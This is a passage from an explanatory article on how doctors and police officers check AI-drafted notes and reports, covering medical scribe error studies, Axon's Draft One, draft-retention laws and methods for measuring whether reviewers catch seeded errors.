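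In all, 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. If the assessed drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained such an error before the physicians edited them. One draft wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

Links would make invented statements easier to catch than misattributed ones. A physician who highlighted the aspirin instruction and found no matching passage would have good reason to delete it. Another draft listed an anxiety drug for the patient when the patient's spouse took it. A link would probably lead to a real exchange about that drug, and a short clip might not make clear who took it.

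The true error rates could be higher. The physicians judged drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours later and apparently from memory, so they couldn't notice that a draft omitted something they had also forgotten. The paper's counts also seem to leave out errors rated 0, such as advice on substance abuse that the physician never gave. But the physicians were volunteers, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested, so they may have picked the ones with problems.

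The pilot did not measure how many errors physicians make when they write notes themselves. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* describes a study that compared notes from 11 AI scribes with notes by 18 clinicians and found that the clinicians' notes were better.

### What edits reveal about checking

The company that supplied the scribe also measured physicians' edits to 960 of the pilot's notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 of the AI's drafts (14.9%) unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

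In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026) treats the unedited notes as a sign that physicians check less once a tool is usually right. That may be true, but the figures don't establish it. Physicians reported no errors in 68% of the drafts they assessed, so someone who read every draft carefully could still have left 143 of the 960 notes unedited. If the unedited notes had serious errors at the same rate as the assessed drafts, about 8 of the 143 went into the record with one. If the physicians read every draft and left only the sound ones unedited, none of the 143 had a serious error. The 960 notes and the 356 assessed drafts are different sets, so the study can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

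The share of words changed is also a poor measure of how carefully a doctor checked a note because it doesn't reflect how important the edits were. Correcting one wrong dose in a 400-word note changes 0.25% of it, while rewriting a paragraph in the doctor's preferred style may change 20%. Physicians edited about 85% of the notes but reported errors in only 32% of the drafts they assessed, so many of the edits were probably about style. Taylor sensibly recommends watching for changes in editing over time, but a doctor who edits less and less may have stopped reading or may be getting better drafts.

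Complaints are an even less reliable guide. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined comments that physicians at a large US hospital system sent from within Abridge's app. The physicians used the app in 50,123 consultations and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. This percentage can't be treated as an error rate because 415 of the 470 physicians never sent a comment, one physician sent 151 of the comments, and doctors may correct a mistake without reporting it.

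The comments are more useful for learning what goes wrong. After the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, the largest group, 72 of 390, was about drugs, including misspelled names, wrong doses and incomplete tapering instructions. Another 59 were about discussions that the draft recorded poorly or left out, such as the risks and benefits of surgery, and 37 were about statements credited to the wrong person or confusion about who was present. A designer could use this list to decide which statements most need a link or a pause.

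### Finding what the draft leaves out

Omissions made up 64 of the 142 errors in the UC Davis pilot (45%) and 7 of the 23 rated 4 or 5. Links from the draft to the recording can't reveal them. If a patient mentioned fatigue and the draft leaves it out, the doctor has no phrase to highlight. The doctor could check every sentence, find them all correct, and sign a note that lacks the most important symptom. Searching the transcript for "tired" would find the omission, but only a doctor who already remembered the fatigue would run that search.

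Software can also mark every part of the transcript that the draft never cites, as Traceable Text did for short written notes. In a consultation, though, nearly all the marked parts would be false alarms, such as greetings, repeated questions and talk about the weather.

Suppose a clinic tries this on 100 consultations. Each has 60 uncited passages, and each passage takes 6 seconds to read. As in the pilot, 18 of the drafts have an omission, and we assume only one in each. The clinic could have the doctor read every uncited passage, or use software to select the ones that seem to matter.

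| Passages the doctor reads | Per note | Omissions found | Total reading time | Time per omission found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uncited passages | 60 | 18 | 10 h | 33 min 20 s |
| Those about symptoms, drugs, tests or plans | 10 | 15 | 1 h 40 min | 6 min 40 s |
| Those that name a drug, dose or test | 2 | 9 | 20 min | 2 min 13 s |

Even with the middle option, 985 of the 1,000 passages are false alarms. This option adds a minute to each note, or 20 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients, which could use up much of the time the scribe saves. Only about one in nine omissions in the pilot was serious, so the doctor would find about one serious omission per hour of reading.

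The narrowest option takes much less work, but it would miss some serious omissions. It would flag the missing CT scan from the pilot. In another draft, the scribe left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. The filter might flag the medication change, but it would miss the weight loss and fatigue unless they came up in the same passage. A clinic could add a short list of symptoms that its doctors never want to miss.

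Marking uncited passages also misses some omissions. If a patient says "I take it twice a day, but it makes me faint" and the draft cites this passage only for the dosing, the software counts the whole passage as covered. To catch the omission, it has to split the passage into separate facts and check the draft for each one. The software also can't flag a finding the doctor saw but never mentioned aloud, or a symptom that speech recognition failed to transcribe.

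The doctor's memory can fill some of these gaps. Before opening the draft, the doctor could type or dictate the three or four points that matter most, and the software could flag any that are missing from the draft. This form of cognitive forcing would raise few flags, and nearly all of them would be worth reading. The software could also list the items that every note of a given kind should cover, such as allergies and follow-up, and show a blank for each one the scribe couldn't fill. Both ideas are untested suggestions, though police software already uses blanks.

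### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, sells Draft One to police departments. The software drafts the narrative part of a report, in which an officer describes what happened. AI drafting is spreading in US policing. KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of departments in Michigan that use it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out these steps:

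1. The officer stops recording. The camera's audio uploads, speech recognition transcribes it, and about five minutes later the officer can request a draft.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest.
3. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate them.
4. The software writes a draft of roughly 200 to 800 words, which the officer inserts into the report or discards.
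5. The officer edits the draft, with the transcript and video available alongside.
6. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report, then copies or submits it.

Draft One uses the camera's audio but not its video. If a man holds a knife and nobody mentions it, the knife won't be in the draft unless the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see and do. This gives the software more information, but it makes the audio less useful for checking the draft. If an officer calls out "he's reaching for his waistband", the transcript and the draft will both include it, and playing the audio will confirm only that the officer said it. A reviewer has to watch the video to find out whether the man did it.

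When an officer adds details in step 3, the software blends them into the draft, and Axon does not store what the officer typed or dictated. The audit trail, a log of who did what in the system, shows that the officer added details but not what they were. A later reader who finds no support for a sentence in the footage therefore can't tell whether the officer supplied it or the AI made it up. Agencies can even let officers produce a draft without a recording.

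Axon's guide describes no links from sentences in the draft to moments in the footage, so the officer has to find the place in the transcript or video. Some users may not be able to play the footage. When an agency creates a new role in Axon's evidence system, people in that role can by default read transcripts and use Draft One but can't view or hear the recordings. Until an administrator changes this setting, they can check a draft only against the transcript, which may contain the same mistakes.

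### Blanks, planted errors and required edits

When the audio lacks a needed detail, Draft One inserts a bracketed note beginning with "INSERT", and the officer can't submit the report until the note is gone. These notes mark omissions, which links can't do. But they appear only when the software detects that something is missing, and the officer can delete one without supplying the detail.

Agencies can also have Draft One insert deliberate errors into a draft to test whether the officer notices them. Axon's examples are absurd, such as a spy ring of "highly trained squirrels". The officer has to remove all the errors before submitting the report. Axon's chief executive acknowledged that most agencies were declining to use the feature, according to *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper from the American Civil Liberties Union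 (ACLU).

An officer can spot a planted error such as a squirrel by skimming the draft, without opening the recording, so these errors test only whether someone has read the draft. Real AI errors are occasionally just as obvious. *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (Cushing, 2026) mentions AI software in Utah that turned a police officer into a frog. Plausible errors, such as the wrong street or the wrong speaker, are more dangerous. Planting errors like these would better test whether officers check the draft against the recording, but one that slipped through could harm a defendant, so the software itself would have to remove every planted error before anyone could file the report.

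A third optional safeguard requires the officer to change 10% to 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet the requirement without correcting anything. In a 400-word draft with one wrong name, fixing the name changes one word, and the officer would have to change 39 more to meet a 10% requirement. Some of those changes could introduce new mistakes. Axon also plans to have Draft One learn each agency's preferred style so that drafts need fewer edits, which would leave officers with even fewer useful changes to make.

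By default, Draft One does not write reports about felonies or arrests, but agencies can lift the restriction. Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that most agencies using the product at the time had enabled it for all incidents. Those may include the incidents where it works worst. The Boulder Police Department in Colorado, which uses Draft One, says drafts can be worse for serious crimes, long interviews, chaotic scenes and overlapping speech, among other situations.

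### The dispute over accuracy and memory

Axon argues in its brochure *Draft One* that it keeps drafts accurate by turning off "creativity", so that they contain only the evidence and the officer's own additions, and by requiring officers to review and sign every report. The Boulder police describe a trial by Axon in which 24 experts, including prosecutors and police commanders, scored 120 narratives without knowing which came from Draft One. Narratives from Draft One scored the same as the others for comprehensiveness, neutrality and objectivity, and better for terminology.

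The trial's five measures did not include accuracy against the recording, and a neutral, well-worded narrative can still be wrong about who said what. Turning off creativity also can't correct a misheard word. Stanley points out that speech recognition makes more mistakes with African American Vernacular English and may do so with other accents, so errors in the drafts could affect some groups more than others.

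Stanley's most distinctive objection is that an AI draft may alter the officer's memory, which is a separate source of evidence from the camera footage. Reading an account of an event can change what a person remembers of it, so an officer who reads the draft first may lose their own memory of what the camera missed, and the report may become a second version of the recording. An officer who made an unjustified search could also find a justification in background audio that they didn't hear at the time. Stanley adds that having to write down the reasons for a search reminds officers of the legal limits on their power.

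This objection applies even if every sentence in the draft matches the recording, so better links would not resolve it. Links could make the problem worse by encouraging officers to replace what they remember with what they hear. Stanley suggests that officers instead record a spoken account in their own words, have software transcribe and tidy it, and keep the audio. Draft One now lets officers dictate an account, but it discards the dictation. If Axon required a short account before showing the draft and kept the original account, reviewers could compare the officer's memory, the footage and the report.

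AI drafts may not even save time. Stanley cites a randomized trial in one police department in which officers with them finished their reports no faster than officers without them. If a department buys the software to save time and careful review takes as much time as the drafts save, officers will be under pressure to review less carefully.

In a later article, *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) warns that a company could train its AI to hide the use of its own products or make them look good. This is a warning about incentives, not evidence that any company has done so. Outsiders could test for it only by comparing many original drafts with the footage, so police departments would need to keep the drafts.

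### Whether anyone keeps the draft

Until late 2025, Axon's Draft One did not keep the AI's original drafts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that the AI's text disappeared once the officer copied it and closed the window. An Axon product manager had explained, "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. EFF argued that if a report contained a falsehood, nobody could tell whether it came from the officer or the AI. It also found that a bug had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

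Axon replied that police departments have never kept rough drafts. In a statement in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, the company said it designed Draft One to match the usual process, in which only the approved report is kept. EFF argues persuasively that editing an AI draft differs from an officer revising their own text, because the officer is signing an account they didn't write.

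Draft One can now keep the AI's original draft for US agencies, according to Axon's 2026 guide, which dates the feature to December 2025. The setting is off by default. When an agency turns it on, Axon saves the draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report, without the planted errors or any later edits.

Usage records have also improved. EFF had complained that departments could not list the officers or reports that used Draft One. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025) already described a partial workaround, which was for an administrator to export every user's activity and filter it in a spreadsheet. The 2026 guide describes a dedicated usage report that covers all of Axon's report-writing products.

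California law now requires more than Axon's default settings provide. The State of California's *SB 524* took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). When an officer uses AI to write any part of a report:

- the report must name the AI program and disclose that AI wrote all or part of it
- the officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true
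- the agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report
- the agency must keep a record, for the same period, of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

A California agency that uses Draft One therefore has to turn on draft retention. It could still break the law by using a second setting, which deletes each draft when the agency deletes the footage behind it. An agency that keeps reports longer than footage would then lose drafts that the law requires it to keep, and Axon's guide warns such agencies not to use the setting. SB 524 itself requires agencies to identify the footage but not to keep it, so a defendant could in principle obtain the first draft after the recording is gone.

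Utah requires less. Under the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agencies must include a disclaimer in reports that contain AI-generated text, and the author must certify that they read and reviewed the report for accuracy. The law does not require agencies to keep drafts.

A second Utah bill, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made agencies publish which safeguards they use, including planted errors and required edits, and whether officers can turn them off. The state Senate passed it 28 to 0. The House ended the bill on March 6, 2026, by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's record (2026). The public in Utah therefore has no general right under these rules to learn whether a department has turned the safeguards on.

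### Who can check later, and what a signature shows

| | Clinical note with Abridge | Police report with Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| From statement to recording | Highlight the text, then play the audio | Find the place in the transcript or video |
| Is the recording kept? | The doctor can play it from the editor, but Abridge's instructions give no retention period | Yes, until the agency's retention period ends |
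| Who can check later? | Someone with access to the note in Abridge's editor, while the audio exists | Supervisors, and lawyers who obtain the footage |
| Does the signature show a check? | No | No |

Recordings of medical consultations are highly private, which is a good reason to delete them soon. Some AI scribes process the sound as it arrives and never store it. The doctor then has no audio to replay, and there is no recording to settle a later dispute over what the patient said. A clinic could compromise by keeping only the clips that the note cites. Someone could use those clips to check the note's statements, but not to find what it left out. Keeping the whole recording for a fixed period after the doctor signs the note would allow both kinds of check.

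The police footage usually still exists after the report is written, and more people have a reason to examine it. The officer wants to finish the report, so a defense lawyer has more incentive to look for mistakes. But many cases never get that scrutiny. Stanley notes that in minor cases the police report is often the only account, apart from the defendant's, that prosecutors and judges see when they decide on charges and sentences. The officer's check matters most in those cases.

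A signature makes someone responsible for a document and may encourage care, but it doesn't show that they checked the document, because people have to sign either way. If officers compare 60% of their reports with the footage and sign all of them, a signed report still has a 60% chance of having been compared. Draft One's standard statement doesn't mention the footage. The officer affirms that the report matches "my recollection of the reported events", which may by then include whatever the officer has just read in the draft. In Draft One's version for agencies that use another company's records system, officers can also copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the statement appears.

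The California and Utah laws require a signature or certification that the officer reviewed the report, but neither requires the officer to play the recording. A preserved first draft shows which words the officer changed, but not whether the officer checked the rest.

A record of which clips reviewers played would be better evidence of checking. Suppose reviewers carefully check 60% of the important statements. They play the clip for 90% of the statements they check, and let it run without listening for 10% of the others. If the log shows playback, the chance that they checked the statement rises from 60% to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or 93%. If it shows no playback, the chance falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or 14%.

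EFF found that Axon's logs already show when an officer opens a piece of evidence, so a supervisor could see that someone had opened a video, but not which sentences they checked against it. Abridge could keep a more detailed log, because the doctor highlights specific text before playing the linked audio. The log could store the highlighted text, how much of the linked audio the doctor played, and any correction that followed.

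A lawyer could use such a log against a doctor who skipped the clip for a dose that turned out to be wrong. Doctors who knew this might play clips just to have them logged. The log would then no longer show whether a doctor had checked a statement, making it as uninformative as the signature. A hospital could reduce the problem by logging only high-stakes statements, such as doses and new diagnoses, and by using the results to improve the software, not to grade individual doctors.

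## Measuring whether the interface helps people catch errors

A designer can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the AI's answers and count how many the reviewers catch. A playback log can't replace this test, because it can show that a reviewer played a clip but not whether the reviewer would have noticed a mistake. Seeded errors also allow a fair comparison of two interfaces, because the reviewers using each one face the same mistakes.

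### Running the test

1. Collect recordings like those people will use the product for, including some with muffled voices, interruptions and long irrelevant stretches.
2. Write a realistic task for each recording, such as telling the neighbors what the committee decided about the roof.
3. Generate the AI's answers, check every statement against the whole recording and correct any mistakes, so that the only errors left are the seeded ones.
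4. Seed errors of several kinds, and keep the right version of each statement as well.
5. Assign each person at random to one interface. Vary which statements are wrong from person to person, so that one unusually easy statement doesn't distort the results.
6. Record each decision, how long it took, which parts of the recording the person played and how confident they were.
7. Tell participants about the false answers afterwards, as Møller and colleagues did.

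Each person should use only one interface, because checking habits learned on one could carry over to another. A group with the recordings but no AI would show whether the assistant is worth having.

| Seeded error | Example | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The answer says the second roofer came in July, but the recording and transcript say June | Rejecting or correcting the date |
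| Wrong speaker | The answer and transcript credit the treasurer's objection to the chair | Rejecting or correcting the name |
| Transcription error | The answer and transcript say "fifteen thousand", but the treasurer says "fifty thousand" | Rejecting or correcting the figure |
| Omission | The summary leaves out a condition the committee set | Adding the condition |
| Right answer, wrong clip | The figure is right, but the link opens at last year's price | Reporting the link and keeping the answer |

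Participants need a way to add missing information, because they can't flag an omission by rejecting a statement. They also need a way to report that a link goes to the wrong clip without rejecting the answer. Results for omissions and wrong clips should stay separate from the main detection rate.

The false statements in the test must be as plausible as the true ones. Irons and colleagues had a model write their false statements, and a researcher then edited them to match the format and level of detail of the right answers, so that style wouldn't give them away. The recording must also make clear whether each statement is true. If two colleagues with plenty of time can't agree on what a speaker said, a statement about it shouldn't be in the test.

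### What to measure

The main results are the error detection rate and the false rejection rate. The test should also give these measures:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Checking rate for wrong answers | Wrong answers for which the person played most of the evidence ÷ all wrong answers |
| Checking rate for right answers | The same, for right answers |
| Time per answer | Total time ÷ all answers, including those accepted at a glance |
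| Confidence gap | Average stated chance of being right − share of decisions that were right |

Comparing how often people check right and wrong answers shows whether they can sense which answers are doubtful. If they check 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, they are choosing no better than at random. If they check 20% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, something is directing their attention to the errors.

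Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording attempted and successful verification separately. A 40% detection rate could mean that people check half of the wrong answers and catch 80% of the errors they check, or that they check every wrong answer and catch 40%. In the first case, the designer needs to get people to open more clips. In the second, the clips need more context or clearer sound. A button for marking an answer as doubtful would also record skepticism, though it might prompt some of that skepticism.

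Time per answer should include every decision. Irons and colleagues timed only correct judgments, which is common in psychology experiments but leaves out wrong answers that people accept in two seconds.

Researchers can measure confidence by asking participants for the percentage chance that each of their decisions is right. If people are 90% sure on average and 75% of their decisions are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 points. The five-point scales in the experiments by Møller and by Irons can show whether confidence falls as mistakes rise, but they can't be used to calculate this gap. If 95% of the AI's answers are right, someone who accepts them all and always claims to be 95% sure has no gap but catches no errors, so it is also worth reporting how confident people were, on average, when they missed an error.

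### Comparing two interfaces

Suppose people judge 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, with each of two interfaces.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | 40% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 2% | 16% |
| Errors caught | 20 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 10 |
| Right answers rejected | 19 | 152 |
| Correct decisions | 95.1% | 83.8% |

Overall accuracy is higher with Interface A, but barely above the 95.0% that someone would score by accepting every answer without checking it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) calls the score a person can get by copying the AI's output the "AI floor".

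Changing from A to B catches 20 more errors and adds 133 needless rejections. B is better if a missed error does more than 133 / 20 = 6.65 times as much harm as a needless rejection. If a needless rejection wastes 2 minutes, a missed error has to waste more than 13.3 minutes. A false report about the roof that wastes an hour is well above that threshold, while a misspelled street name is probably below it. If B also takes 5 seconds longer per answer, that adds 83 minutes in total and raises the threshold to about 17.5 minutes.

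The ratio depends on how common errors are. If *p* is the share of answers that are wrong,

break-even ratio = (extra false rejection rate / extra detection rate) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Here the ratio is (0.14 / 0.40) × (0.95 / 0.05) = 6.65. If 30% of answers were wrong, as in Irons and colleagues' experiment, the ratio for the same two interfaces would be 0.82, and B would look better even if a missed error did slightly less harm than a needless rejection. A designer should therefore take the two rates from the test but weigh them using the product's own error rate.

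### Better judgment or more suspicion

People might catch more errors with Interface B because it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, or because it makes them more suspicious of every answer. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of these two effects.

The theory assumes that each answer gives a person some impression of being wrong. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap. The person rejects any answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means more suspicion. If *z* converts a percentage to its position on a standard bell curve,

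*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(detection rate) + *z*(false rejection rate)]

For A, *d*′ is −0.25 − (−2.05) = 1.80 and *c* is 1.15. For B, *d*′ is 0.84 − (−0.99) = 1.84 and *c* is 0.08. People tell right answers from wrong ones almost equally well with either interface, but they are much more suspicious with B. The theory predicts that if people using A became suspicious enough to reject 16% of right answers, they would catch 79% of the errors. A designer might therefore get most of B's benefit by keeping A and changing only the instructions. With an interface that improved judgment, people might catch 80% of errors while rejecting only 2% of right answers, which would give a *d*′ of 2.90.

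The detection and false rejection rates derived earlier from the CSIRO experiment follow much the same pattern as this example. They give a *d*′ of about 2.0 for the whole article, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for AI explanations. On this reading, the explanations mostly made people more inclined to accept answers and had little effect on their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The estimates are rough because *d*′ is very sensitive to small changes in a false rejection rate near 2%.

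The formulas also fail when someone catches every error or none, because *z* is then infinite. A common fix replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*) and 0% with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of answers used to calculate the rate. Someone who catches all six seeded errors would then be scored as catching 91.7%. The theory's bell curves are also an approximation, so a report should always give the two original rates beside *d*′.

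### Measures of appropriate reliance

Other measures compare a person's final decision with what they thought before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers haven't settled on a single measure, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent work, found three competing views of what reliance means.

Suppose a doctor writes down 100 details of consultations from memory and then sees an AI draft that differs on every one. The draft is right about 60 of them and the doctor about the other 40. The doctor switches to the draft's version of 70 details, and the draft is right about 50 of those.

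*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures reliance with two percentages. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when theirs was wrong and the AI's was right, here 50 of 60, or 83%. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong, here 20 of 40, or 50%. The doctor usually accepts correct advice, but gives up half of the correct details when the AI contradicts them.

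Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures with 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 72% without highlighting and 69% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Final accuracy was 54% without highlighting and 56% with it, so measuring accuracy alone would have shown little difference.

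Published percentages of this kind often have different denominators. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. Those cases seem to include ones where the AI was also right, so the percentage would be small for any AI that is seldom wrong. It can't be compared with Schemmer and colleagues' percentages.

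Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, here 70%. (*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the "switch fraction".) They then ask how much each kind of mistake costs:

- Always following the draft, the better of the two sources, would give 60 right details.
- Choosing correctly every time would give 100.
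- Following the draft 70 times, but on the best possible 70 details, would give 90.
- The doctor actually gets 70 right.

The doctor therefore loses 100 − 90 = 10 details by following the draft too often, and 90 − 70 = 20 by following it on the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the 40 details that perfect choices could add to the better source, which gives a reliance loss of 0.25 and a discrimination loss of 0.5. This doctor needs help telling good details from bad ones more than a general warning about the AI. In practice nobody may have enough information to choose correctly every time, so researchers have to estimate the best achievable score.

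Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed an earlier experiment with LSAT questions. People had followed the AI too often, but this did little harm, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that even perfect choices between its answers and their own would barely have improved on the AI alone, whatever the interface. A test for a meeting assistant therefore needs to include errors that a person with the recording can catch.

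Both sets of measures suit doctors and police officers, who remember the event, but not a member who missed the meeting and has no first answer to give. Asking for a first answer is also a form of cognitive forcing, so it changes the behavior the test is supposed to measure. For the member, the detection and false rejection rates are enough.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did. Laboratory tests often include a target in half of the images, but in breast cancer screening only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

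*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one. This threshold, called the criterion, shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity didn't change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Professional radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

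The results for interfaces A and B could therefore come from the *same* interface, tested once with 5% of the answers wrong (A) and once with half of them wrong (B). Results for two interfaces are comparable only if the tests had the same share of errors. If checking statements works like visual search, a designer can estimate *d*′ from a short test with many errors, but needs a test with a realistic share of errors to estimate the detection rate.

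Checking may not work like visual search. The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, and users of a meeting assistant seldom learn that. Caruso and colleagues cite a road-hazard experiment in which the shift appeared only with such feedback. In some tasks where people sorted items one at a time without feedback, they even became more willing to report a target when targets were rare. Until someone runs the experiment with AI answers, a test should give participants only the feedback that the product gives.

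### How a test can mislead

People can open and play a clip without comparing it with the answer, so clicks alone don't show that they checked it. Deliberately adding errors to some answers helps, because people who play the clip for most of the wrong answers and still accept them either aren't really checking or can't hear the problem.

**Instructions.** Irons and colleagues told participants to judge whether each answer was correct. Møller and colleagues told theirs to answer however they preferred, which is closer to ordinary use. Running both versions is worthwhile. If people catch 75% of errors when told to verify but 25% when only given a task, such as writing to the neighbors, then the evidence is good enough but few people look at it. In the second version, participants who don't open a clip should stay in the results, because their not opening it is partly an effect of the interface.

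**Satisfaction.** A designer who picks the interface with the best ratings could easily pick the one that leads people to miss the most errors. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people with AI explanations caught the fewest errors. Yet compared with people who had the whole article, they reported less workload and rated their supporting information more useful (4.5 against 4.1 out of 5) and easier to use (4.2 against 3.6). Blanchard and colleagues describe a search experiment in which people enjoyed the AI tool more even when their decisions were less accurate.

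### How many people to test

Suppose the designer wants to tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 75%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of judgments of wrong answers needed for each interface is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25] / (0.75 − 0.60)² = 149

If each person sees several wrong answers, the results from one person are not independent, because careful people tend to catch more of the errors than careless people do. The designer therefore has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of wrong answers per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same person. The designer can estimate *ρ* from a pilot study. The table assumes that *ρ* is 0.2, 5% of answers are wrong and each answer takes 30 seconds.

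| Wrong answers per person | All answers per person | Time per person | People per interface | Total time per interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 min | 149 | 25 h |
| 2 | 40 | 20 min | 90 | 30 h |
| 3 | 60 | 30 min | 70 | 35 h |
| 6 | 120 | 1 h | 50 | 50 h |
| 12 | 240 | 2 h | 40 | 80 h |

Testing more people for less time each takes fewer hours in total. But every participant has to learn the interface, and someone who judges only 20 answers has little time to get into the habit of trusting it. Two or three wrong answers per person is a reasonable compromise. If 30% of answers were wrong, a participant would see six wrong answers in only 10 minutes, which is why researchers like high error rates. Irons and colleagues tested 54 people per group, with four or five wrong answers each, based on a calculation that assumed a medium-sized effect.

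These numbers are minimums. Peh and colleagues point out that questions about the same material are not independent either, so the designer learns less from ten errors in one noisy recording than from ten errors in ten recordings. If everyone sees the same three errors, the result may apply only to those three. The table also covers only one overall detection rate, so to compare the interfaces on transcription errors alone, the designer needs that many transcription errors.

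### What to monitor after release

A product's logs record the answers people reject, but not the errors they miss. To estimate those, someone has to check a random sample of accepted answers against the recordings. Suppose users accept 10,000 answers in a month and correct 100 real errors. A reviewer checks 300 of the accepted answers and finds 6 wrong, or 2%, which suggests that users missed about 200 errors. Their detection rate is then 100 / (100 + 200) = 33%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 59%, so the reviewer should add to the sample each month. Checking a sample of rejected answers would show how often users reject correct ones.

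The designer should track how often people check answers against the source, both over time and by type of statement. A drop in playback for statements about doses or sums of money matters more than a drop in the average. The designer should also repeat the citation audit after any change to the system, because people who have learned to trust the links will keep trusting them if the change makes them worse.

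Where mistakes are serious, designers can keep seeding errors after release. Airports already test screeners this way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and immediately tells the screener when one was fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

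Seeding known errors may also help people catch real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Students found more of the real targets when the researchers added displays with a known T and gave feedback on them, and false alarms stayed rare. But the benefit depended on how closely the known targets resembled the real ones, so planting wrong dates may do little to help people catch misidentified speakers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, however, reports that bursts of frequent targets also raised false alarms in earlier work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases led to no more cancers being detected than double screening did.

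Reviewers should know that the system uses seeded errors. The results measure a group's detection rate much more reliably than an individual's. Someone who catches 7 of 10 seeded errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, a range too wide to justify disciplining a nurse or an officer. In a team of 50, giving each person 10 seeded errors would be enough to detect a serious decline in the team's rate. The organization should decide before release how large a decline would make it withdraw the feature.
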